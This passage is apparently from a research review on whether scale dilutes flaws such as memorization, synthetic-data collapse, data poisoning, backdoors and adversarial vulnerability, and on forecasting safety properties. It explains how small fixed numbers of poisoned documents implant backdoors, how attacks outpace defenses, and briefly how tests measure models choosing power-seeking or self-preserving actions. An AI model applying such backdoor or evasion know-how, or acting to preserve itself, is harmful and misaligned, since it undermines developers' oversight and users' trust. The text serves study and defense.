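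Detecting a document is also different from extracting it. Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked texts by how likely they were to be in the training set, and 713 of the top 1,000 were. But reproducing even the most extractable of these with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

Despite the protection for single documents, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference methods still work on large models if an investigator combines results from many documents, as a publisher with a large archive could. Fine-tuned models are also much more vulnerable, according to earlier work summarized in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026).

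### When copies multiply with the corpus

All of these successes would be weaker if a larger corpus contained more copies of the same text. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-copies in 192 million web documents after exact duplicates had been removed. They drew samples of different sizes and measured how similar each document was to its closest match. Similarity rose slowly and predictably up to about a million documents, then much faster beyond 10 million. In a collection of AI-written text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

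In more capable models, a wider range of texts also acted like copies of one another. Kazdan and colleagues compared how a model's parameters would change after training on a document and on its translation. In weaker models, the changes depended mostly on surface features such as the language. In stronger models, the two changes were much more alike, so a translation acted more like a second copy of the original. The study measured training signals and loss, not whether a model reveals private passages.

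*HUBBLE* has more direct evidence on private text. Wei and colleagues trained additional models on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. When an attacker knew all but one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model still gave the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 100% when trained on exact copies. When the attacker knew only the person's name, the model trained on rewordings revealed more than the one trained on exact copies, at least at high duplication counts. Removing exact duplicates would therefore not keep the effective number of copies fixed.

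The planted book passages suggest why dilution so often fails for popular books. With equal numbers of copies, the 1-billion-parameter model memorized passages from popular and obscure books about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model memorized the popular ones only slightly better. Fame apparently made little difference, which fits the explanation that models memorize famous books because websites quote them. A developer who collects more of the web will probably collect more of those quotations too.

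## What decides whether a problem dilutes?

A problem dilutes most easily when its errors cancel out. When they don't, the outcome depends on whether the rest of the training data corrects them and on how much a model of a given size learns from each bad example. Researchers have tested some of these explanations directly, but others are still conjecture.

### Errors that cancel and errors that agree

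Suppose someone estimates a temperature by averaging n readings, each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 10 degrees. The expected squared error of the average is 100/n, so the typical error is 10/√n degrees, which shrinks as n grows. Now suppose that a share e = 1% of the thermometers also read d = 5 degrees too high. They shift the average by e × d = 0.05 degrees, however many readings there are.

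| Readings | Typical random error | Shift if 1% of readings are faulty | Shift if 100 readings are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

Up to 40,000 readings, the noise is larger than the shift, so a small dataset would hardly reveal the fault. Beyond that, the shift is larger, and more data barely helps.

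Random labels behave like the noise in this example, while stereotypes and popular misconceptions behave more like the faulty 1%. The last column shows that even a systematic error fades if the number of faulty readings stays fixed. If a model simply averaged its training data, 250 poisoned documents would have little effect in a large enough dataset, so the poisoning results need a different explanation.

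### A fixed share of machine-made data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, derived an error floor of this kind for training data that other models have generated. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can follow from training on such data. They analyzed linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of input features. In the simplest case, with far more examples than features, the expected squared error on real data is approximately

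σ²k/n + p²c²

where n is the number of training examples, k the number of features and σ² the noise in the labels. The synthetic share of the data is p, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels departs from the real one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which is the square of a share times a gap, just as the thermometer shift is e × d.

According to the abstract, as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. Under the formula, this happens only once the training set is very large. With p = 0.01, the floor is 0.0001c², and if σ and c both equal 1, the noise term stays above it until there are 10,000 training examples per feature. "Collapse" is a strong word for such a small error, but the floor rises with the square of the synthetic share, so at 10% it is a hundred times higher.

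The proof assumes that real and synthetic inputs follow the same normal distribution and differ only in the rule for labeling them. It also assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed as the data grows. If the share falls toward zero, so does the floor. Giving the synthetic data less weight in training doesn't remove the problem unless the weight also approaches zero. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data that follows a different rule from the test data, so the same mathematics would apply to a mistake that many people make in the same way.

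They also studied model size, using a simplified neural network in which training adjusts only the last layer. When the network had fewer adjustable parameters than training examples, poor synthetic data generally did more harm to larger networks. Past the interpolation threshold, where the two numbers are equal, it could do less harm to larger networks, but the harm did not disappear.

Experiments on handwritten digits showed the predicted plateau. In experiments on short children's stories, synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data, and the researchers expected a plateau but did not reach one. They then trained language models with 124 million, 166 million and 204 million parameters entirely on synthetic stories. The larger models did better than the smaller ones with fewer than about 10 billion training tokens, and worse with more than about 30 billion. These results agree with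 the theory, but a test on purely synthetic data can't show how model size changes the effect of a 1% share.

Deliberate damage to a model's general quality also seems to depend on the share of training data that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of otherwise identical language models, one on clean data and one with a share ε of its training tokens corrupted. The corrupted model's perplexity on clean text was higher by a proportion of roughly Cε^a. They proved that a must normally be 2 if the training objective varies smoothly with ε and the clean model has reached its optimum, which matches the squared share in the regression formula. In their language models, a was not a whole number. They attribute this to rare but informative examples, though they call part of that explanation a modeling hypothesis.

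Both C and a rose with model size. At small shares these changes have opposite effects, because raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. Larger models are therefore not necessarily more sensitive to a trace of corrupted text. Each pair of models trained on the same number of tokens, so the share and the absolute amount of corrupted text rose together. The experiment therefore shows how damage grows with the amount of corrupted text, but it is a weaker test of what happens when a fixed amount is mixed with more clean text.

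### Why a poisoning rate can mislead

A poisoning rate compares the planted documents with the entire training set. But a language model learns what to write after a trigger mostly from the passages that contain the trigger. The more relevant quantity is therefore the conditional share, the share of bad examples among training examples with a particular feature.

Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in which a rare string is followed by gibberish, and the string occurs nowhere else. The conditional share is 100%. Adding a billion documents that lack the string greatly lowers the poisoning rate but leaves the conditional share at 100%. If 1,000 clean documents also contain the string, followed by ordinary text, the conditional share falls to 250/1,250, or 20%. A model that matched these proportions would write gibberish after the string every time in the first case and a fifth of the time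 in the second.

This would explain why unrelated clean text does so little against a backdoor, but a model evidently needs enough poisoned examples as well as consistent ones. A hundred poisoned documents also give a conditional share of 100%, yet no attack with 100 documents succeeded in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. Those experiments did not vary the number of clean documents that contained the trigger, so the drop to 20% remains a prediction.

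In agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, an ordinary-looking file path worked much better as a trigger than a rare string, even though clean text should contain more competing uses of ordinary words. The particular paths may still have been rare, and a model may learn to connect a command with a file path more easily than with meaningless symbols.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about image generators. What a generator draws for "dog" depends largely on the training pictures whose captions mention dogs. The paper uses this to argue against the common assumption that poisoning a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures would take millions of poisoned samples. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the pictures, or 240,000. Even counting pictures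 with related captions, such as "puppy" for "dog", more than 92% of the concepts each covered less than 0.2% of the collection.

Their simplest attack paired captions about one thing, such as dogs, with pictures of another, such as cats. Corrupting one concept this way took 500 to 1,000 poisoned samples. Fifty carefully optimized samples were enough to give Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, a high chance of drawing a cow when asked for a car.

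The rarity of each concept can't fully explain numbers this small. "Alien" appears with 0.0087% of the pictures, but that is about 52,000, so 1,000 poisoned samples would make up less than 2% of the pictures with that word. One likely reason the attacks worked anyway is that the study included models that had already finished training and then received an update, which contains fewer clean pictures of any concept than the original dataset. Another likely reason is that the researchers designed their samples to all push the model the same way, whereas ordinary pictures of dogs vary in composition and wording and so partly cancel one another's influence.

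Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, also studied theoretically how a model can learn a trigger that occurs in a tiny share of its data. They analyzed a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class and gives those examples the wrong label. If the model can only reweight features it already has, the strength needed for a successful attack grows as π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. If training can also create a feature that detects the trigger, as it does in modern networks, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4).

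In the main poisoning study, the largest model's training set was about 22 times the size of the smallest compute-optimal one. Cutting the poisoned share by that factor would require a trigger 4.7 times as strong under the first rule but only 2.2 times as strong under the second. Networks trained on three standard image datasets also needed weaker triggers when they could learn new features. The theory therefore makes it more plausible that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough as training sets grow, but doesn't prove it, because extra clean data still dilutes the poison somewhat even under the second rule. A trigger's strength is also harder to define for a string of characters than for a pattern added to an image.

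Clean examples that lack the trigger can strengthen a backdoor by teaching the model that its behavior should depend on the trigger. The homeopathic learning experiments by Clarke and colleagues showed this further consequence of the conditional share.

### How much larger models learn from each example

Larger models are more sample-efficient, which can offset dilution because a rare example needs fewer appearances to have an effect. In its summary of the literature, *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that larger models can memorize text after fewer repetitions.

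One reason may be that the same material takes up less of a larger model's capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compared how long small models took to memorize datasets of different sizes. Most of the variation in time disappeared when it was plotted against the fraction of a model's capacity that the dataset would fill. The curve is an empirical fit, not a derivation.

Training itself may also increase sample efficiency. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), sequences that models memorized later in training tended to need fewer presentations. After a switch to new data, the largest single-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some sequences from one presentation. If large language models behave the same way, a longer training run surrounds a rare document with more clean text, but it also makes the model better at learning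 from a single exposure late in the run.

### Abrupt changes with size and frequency

These effects can be abrupt. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested whether they could recall details such as a person's birthplace. They used new sentence templates each time a biography appeared, so the test measured knowledge of facts rather than of exact wording.

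In training runs with 320,000 biographies and 32 billion tokens, models below a critical size recalled almost nothing, and accuracy rose quickly to above 60% once models passed that size. The share of biographies in the training data had a similar threshold. For a model with 70 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data and climbed steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, given four times as many biographies, stayed near zero at 30% and reached 80% at 40%.

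Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies making up 20% of the training data, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer. Its accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Repeating a text many times therefore does not guarantee that a model learns it if the model is small and other text competes for its capacity.

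In one experiment, keeping only 56% of the biographies and repeating them more often to fill the same share of the training data raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%. When 62.5% were kept, each biography again appeared too rarely, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. It has limited capacity and does best to spend it where it lowers the overall loss most. A fact that appears rarely is worth less than another improvement in predicting web text, so the model ignores it. A larger model has already captured the most valuable patterns in the web text, and its next improvement there is smaller, so rarer facts become worth storing. Under this theory, the frequency a fact needs is proportional to

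1/M^(α + 1)

where M is the model's capacity and α is the exponent with which loss on web text falls as models grow. For their web data, α was about 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. A direct test, with biographies making up 1% of the data, gave 1.152. Three families of open models showed a similar pattern on questions about real people and things, with Wikipedia page views standing in for frequency, though the slope differed between families.

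In compute-optimal training, a model with ten times the parameters gets ten times as much training data, so the frequency of a fixed number of copies falls by a factor of 10. The measured exponent implies that the frequency the model needs falls by more, a factor of 10^1.152, or about 14. The larger model would therefore need about 30% fewer copies than the smaller one, so the count stays nearly constant. If the data grows tenfold but the model stays the same size, the same law implies strong dilution, because the model needs ten times as many copies.

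This calculation extrapolates from small models learning invented facts, so it does not establish a law of poisoning. Gu and colleagues also caution that the jumps may be less visible in real datasets, where facts vary in difficulty and cross their thresholds at different points. But the calculation fits Bordt and colleagues' experiments on leaked test questions, in which the benefit of four copies grew when model and data increased together and faded when only the data increased.

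### Why copies faded but poisoned documents did not

In *HUBBLE*, Wei and colleagues found that models memorized a passage less when the same number of copies was mixed into five times as much text. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents still worked when mixed into nearly 22 times as much text. Both teams kept the amount of planted text fixed and increased the clean data around it, so their results seem to conflict.

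Model size accounts for some of the difference. *HUBBLE* compared the two datasets using the same 8-billion-parameter design, while the poisoning study mostly trained larger models on larger datasets. A passage needed only about a quarter as many copies to be equally detectable in the larger *HUBBLE* model, so growth in model size could have canceled much of the dilution in the poisoning study.

It can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed number of poisoned examples also worked when model size stayed the same in tests. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues increased the clean data a hundredfold with little effect. According to their fitted formula, the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. If the formula held far beyond the tested range, a 50% success rate would take about 24 poisoned examples in a dataset of a billion,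 compared with 17 in a dataset of 1,000.

*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number of poisoned and clean examples across 161 fine-tuning runs of a single open model, Qwen3-4B, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half the dataset, and success became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, but the failures at high shares of poisoned data are good evidence that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

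For pretraining, there is less evidence at a fixed model size. The runs with half and double the usual data span only a fourfold range of dataset sizes. If the required number of poisoned documents grew with the square root of the dataset size, it would double across that range and could still fall between the 100 and 250 documents that the researchers tested. The similar learning curves make a doubling less likely. The experiments that resumed Pythia's training covered a fiftyfold range of poisoning rates, but they lasted only 300 steps, which left little time for forgetting.

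The kind of material planted may matter too. In the poisoning study, each document contained a trigger followed by 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random. The gibberish differed between documents, but all of them followed the same rule, that any token may follow the trigger. With 250 documents, the model had at least 100,000 chances to learn this rule. Private passages share no such rule. Learning one person's birthplace doesn't help a model learn another's, so the model has to learn each passage separately.

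*HUBBLE* reports some evidence that its planted text stayed isolated in this way. Training on leaked test questions mostly did not improve the models' answers to other questions from the same tests. On one common-sense test, models even did worse on leaked questions presented in a new format than on questions they had never seen.

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of material more directly. They planted altered sequences in the training data of small language models and of similar models trained on number sequences. In the noise condition, they changed random positions in each sequence, so every sequence had its own alterations. In the backdoor condition, every token after a trigger became the same fixed token. The models needed fewer passes over the data to learn the backdoors than to learn the noise. By the end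 of training, the four-layer models had these rates of memorization:

| Training data | Backdoored sequences memorized | Noisy sequences memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Wikipedia text | 100% | 13.1% |

The backdoors were also harder than memorized noise to remove from the Wikipedia model by switching off selected neurons or weights. Ten of the eleven methods tested reduced memorized noise to below 1.5% but left more than 93% of the backdoored sequences in place. Further training on unrelated clean data removed both completely, so a learned rule can still be overwritten, at least in small models.

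These results support the idea that a shared rule is easier to learn than isolated details, but the tests also differed in other ways. Repeating one token is much simpler than reproducing random changes. The noise test was also stricter, because the model was given the original version of a sequence and had to produce the altered continuation. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) gives related evidence, reporting that a network learned correct image labels, which follow general patterns, faster than random ones.

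Even when examples all share one rule, a model can fail to learn it if the examples are too rare. Gu and colleagues found the same abrupt thresholds when they replaced biographies with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line, which all use a single rule. If their theory is right, backdoors should have a threshold frequency too. No experiment has established why tests of poisoned documents haven't found one. The reason may be that the trigger is so distinctive, that the rule is so simple, or that the tests did not use low enough frequencies.

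The studies may also look more different than they are because of how they measured success. Once a measure reaches its maximum, it can stay there even as the underlying effect weakens. At 256 copies, membership inference on *HUBBLE*'s planted passages was almost perfect even for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The poisoning study's successful attacks used 250 or 500 documents. At these counts, both studies found a strong effect in their largest datasets, and the dilution in *HUBBLE* was easier to see at lower counts.

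A test with a high threshold can also miss weak learning. Wei and colleagues measured the loss and detected memorization of Wikipedia passages repeated four times, but a test that required exact reproduction detected none until there were 16 copies. A pass-or-fail test could similarly miss a weakly learned backdoor.

Saturation is a less convincing explanation of the poisoning results. Gibberish drawn evenly from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, as in that study, can have a perplexity of about 200,000, so the observed increases of more than 200 were far below the maximum. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, before any measure could have saturated. And because 250 documents were enough for the largest model, the number needed can't have grown faster than about the 0.3 power of the dataset's size.

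Given that limit, the two studies' results are compatible if backdoors dilute slightly and separate passages dilute more. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, a fivefold increase in data, as in *HUBBLE*, would raise the required count by a factor of up to 1.6. *HUBBLE* spaced its copy counts by factors of four, which is too coarse to measure so small a change precisely.

Explanations for why separate passages would dilute more are still conjecture. Morris and colleagues suggest that as a training set outgrows a model's capacity, the model replaces details of individual examples with more useful general knowledge. A simple backdoor needs little capacity because one rule covers every poisoned document. Clean text may also compete more directly with a passage than with a backdoor, because thousands of ordinary biographies follow "was born in" with other places, while almost no clean text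 contains a meaningless trigger. Testing these explanations would require planting passages and backdoors in the same models and varying only the amount of clean text.

### Sorting the cases

In the table below, "tested" means that researchers varied the relevant quantity or measured its effect, not that they settled the cause.

| Problem | Quantity that matters most | Tested | Still conjecture |
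|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | Share | Larger datasets offset more noise, and larger batches help errors cancel | Little, for noise that is truly random |
| Haphazard web captions | Share | More raw data compensated for poor captions at an unchanged share | That the captions' errors cancel |
| Machine-generated data | Share | A proof for simple models and small experiments | The size of the floor in commercial models |
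| Damage to general quality | Share | Perplexity rose as a power of the corrupted share | Why the exponent is not a whole number |
| Simple backdoors | Count | Fixed counts worked across a 22-fold range of pretraining data and a 100-fold range of fine-tuning data | That missing clean uses of the trigger and a shared rule explain this |
| Backdoors in agents | Count in fine-tuning; model size in pretraining at a fixed share | Both effects, in separate studies | Whether a fixed count is enough in pretraining |
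| Private passages and leaked test questions | Count relative to total data, and model size | Researchers varied both separately | That limited capacity causes the dilution |
| Famous books | Count | Planted passages from famous and obscure books behaved much alike | That quotations on other websites supply the extra copies |
| Poisoned concepts in image generators | Conditional share | Few pictures cover each concept, and small attacks work | How much of the success comes from that rarity |
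| Backdoors that clean data strengthens | Conditional share | Matched clean examples without the trigger strengthened the effect in fine-tuning | The regression explanation, and any effect in pretraining |
| Gender associations in image models | Conditional share | The share of women in pictures for a word predicted much of the bias | That more data in the same proportions would leave the bias unchanged |
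| Popular misconceptions | Conditional share, and model size | Larger models without later training were less truthful | That the proportions in the training text explain this |
| Harmful fine-tuning data without a trigger | Model size | Larger models learned more of the behavior at a fixed share | That sample efficiency is the cause |
| Covert prejudice about dialect | Model size | Larger models showed more of it | Why it grows |
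| Sycophancy before post-training | Unclear | Results on model size differ between model families | That it comes from how people write online |
| Backdoors that reinforcement learning strengthens | None of these; reward decides | The behavior spread when it earned more reward | Whether this happens outside favorable test conditions |

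## What do these cases show about forecasting safety properties?

The cases show that developers can't count on scale to dilute every flaw, but not how often it fails to do so. Forecasts recorded before the outcome are better evidence because nobody can adjust them afterwards, but few of them concern safety. In one public contest, models' resistance to adversarial inputs improved more slowly than forecasters expected, while their performance in mathematics and general knowledge improved much faster than expected.

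### What a collection of failures can show

Researchers are more likely to publish surprising results, so counting published cases gives a distorted picture of how often scale fails to shrink a problem. Suppose researchers make 1,000 predictions that scale will shrink some problem, and 950 are correct. If they publish all 50 failures but only one in twenty successes, a reader will find 50 failures and about 48 successes. Scale will seem to fail about half the time, when the true rate is 5%.

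Nobody knows how often scale dilutes a problem and how often it fails to. Some researchers publish successes, as Rolnick and colleagues did with random labels, while others look for failures. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse, so its 11 winners don't indicate how common such tasks are.

It is also uncertain what researchers expected. Walsh wrote down an expectation about memorization, but for social bias and poisoning, the evidence comes mostly from people who were disputing the expectation. Researchers who overturn a consensus have some reason to describe it as more solid than it was. In the case of poisoning, a senior member of Bowen and colleagues' team had predicted that larger models would be easier to poison.

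Selection distorts the tally more than it distorts a controlled experiment. If 250 poisoned documents work in a small training set and in one 22 times as large, that comparison holds regardless of what went unpublished. One sound counterexample is also enough to refute the rule that scale always dilutes flaws. To estimate how often the rule fails, someone would have to choose a list of questions in advance, including those likely to have dull answers. Such lists exist for AI progress in general. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned forecasts from Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

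### Forecasts recorded in advance

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best result that any system would achieve on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition problems, and another, MMLU, of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. The others were a video recognition test and a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs altered to fool an image classifier. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

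| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered photographs (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The results for mathematics and general knowledge fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Robustness, meaning performance under attack, was the only area where progress was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

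The evidence for the robustness half of that contrast is weak, because it comes from one image benchmark over one year and the result was still inside the 90% interval. A single record also depends heavily on timing. The 50.3% result in mathematics came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so a one-day delay would have turned the contest's largest underestimate into an overestimate.

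The forecasters were still too cautious about mathematics. Weak incentives might have been one reason, since prize money averaged about $80 per participant for each benchmark. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviewed only mathematics and general knowledge, so it gave no second result for robustness. The best scores had reached 69.6% in mathematics and 86.4% in general knowledge. Steinhardt had registered personal forecasts this time, and the results fell at their 41st and 66th percentiles, well within the expected range. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again missed the general-knowledge score by a wide margin.

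That review also covered a separate 2022 tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting many kinds of events. They initially gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, but it had passed that mark by June 2023.

More recent forecasts of capabilities have also tended to be too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most members of the same forecasting panel expected, but the best score had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024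 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Some forecasts were accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Todd and most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment.

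Todd's review dealt mainly with capabilities and revenue, so it can't show whether people make the same mistake about safety. The 2021 contest hints that they may make the opposite one. Anyone who responded to the surprise in mathematics by expecting faster progress everywhere would have made a worse forecast for robustness.

### Has robustness come with scale?

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. The opponents won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. This happened even though Go seems a favorable setting for robustness, since the best programs play far better than any person and an opponent can only make legal moves.

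*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already created the first by adding positions from the known attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a program on a different type of neural network. None of the defenses withstood newly trained opponents.

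With the added positions, KataGo never lost to the original opponent. But further training, using 8% as much compute as the defense, raised that opponent's win rate to 92%. After the nine rounds, the defender beat all but the last of the opponents it had faced. A newly trained opponent still won 81% of games at one superhuman setting, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. The new attacks were mostly variations on the old one, and people found them no harder to defend against.

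These experiments show that a system can far exceed human ability on average and still perform very poorly in the worst case, which a forecast based on average strength would have missed. They did not isolate the effect of scale, because they did not compare otherwise similar programs of different sizes.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of model size directly. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, on tasks such as separating spam from ordinary email. They then ran automated attacks and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. Including answers that were already wrong would have made a weak model's ordinary mistakes look like poor robustness.

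Size had no consistent effect on how often attacks succeeded against models that hadn't been trained to resist them. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size didn't seem to help.

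Size helped more when the researchers trained the models on examples of attacks. Larger models learned more from each example, although each example also took more compute. This sample efficiency may make larger models easier to poison, but it also lets them learn a defense from fewer examples.

The attacker still had the advantage at every size tested. If both sides doubled their compute, the attack succeeded more often. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that large enough models, with enough training against attacks, could eventually require more compute to attack than to defend.

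*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a later study, supports the same cautious reading. It measured robustness by how much computation an attacker has to use, testing Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Attacking the larger models took more computation, but their resistance did not improve to the same degree, and the benefit of size varied with the type of attack.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

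A forecaster might try to predict by argument which safety properties will improve without special effort. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists plausible arguments on both sides. One is that scale will solve robustness because a superintelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks. Another is that it won't, because attackers will improve along with defenders.

They tested such claims by comparing 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge, language and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (71%). They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score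 means safer behavior.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Quality of conversation, a common measure of alignment | 79% |
| Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 20% |
| Avoiding bias (three tests) | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass refusals (three tests) | −43% to −28% |
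| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (three tests) | −88% to −81% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study largely tracked general capability. A developer could raise several of these scores just by training a more capable model, which would also know more about weapons. Safetywashing, the term in the study's title, means presenting such capability gains as progress on safety.

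Similar-sounding tests gave very different results. Among image models, accuracy on naturally confusing pictures correlated 98% with general accuracy, but resistance to alterations computed to fool the model correlated −42%. The researchers conclude that intuitive arguments are a poor guide to what scale will improve. This is reasonable, though they did not ask anyone to record predictions before seeing the results.

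The weaker correlations are also uncertain. With 26 independent models and no real relationship, a correlation beyond about 39% in either direction would occur one time in twenty. Most of the figures for bias and for resistance to attempts to bypass refusals fall within 39% of zero, so they don't establish that either property gets worse. The models also had different developers and post-training, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of size.

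The correlation for sycophancy was almost the same in base models (−66%), so post-training alone can't explain it. For misconceptions, the correlation in base models was 70%. Larger GPT-3 models did worse on the misconceptions benchmark in 2021, so anyone extending that trend to later models would have predicted the wrong direction. Scores on this benchmark may overstate real progress because it contains surface clues and some of its questions have leaked.

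### Failures that appear only across very many queries

Risk can also grow with use, even if the model never changes. Suppose every query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer. A test with 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. After 500,000 queries, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500,000 ≈ 99%

If a single failure could do serious harm, a low failure rate is little comfort.

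*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates such risks from a small test. It first finds each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have a probability of one in a million. The forecast depends on how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows.

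If we write that probability as 10^(−z), then under the method z shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million (z = 6) and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (z = 4), the factor is 2/3. The forecast for 10,000 queries is z ≈ 2.67, or about 1 in 460, and for 100,000 queries it is z ≈ 1.78, or about 1 in 60.

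The researchers calculate −log(−log p) for each query's probability p and fit a straight line through the ten highest values, plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, gives a reason to expect such a line for many distributions. They leave typical queries out of the fit because those are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

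They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their tests of this kind, which used 100 to 1,000 queries for evaluation, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. This difference matters because an underestimate makes a model seem safer than it is.

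Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled many responses to each query and checked them for a key ingredient or term. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

They also tested whether some developer instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant, would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the small test had raised the probability of such a choice above 50%, the forecasts' average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it would do when it can act freely.

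The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. Attackers break this assumption by changing their approach when an attempt fails. The tests also extrapolated at most a thousandfold, while widely used models answer billions of queries a day. The method would completely miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the test, because even the ten highest probabilities would come from ordinary queries.

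### Errors that recur

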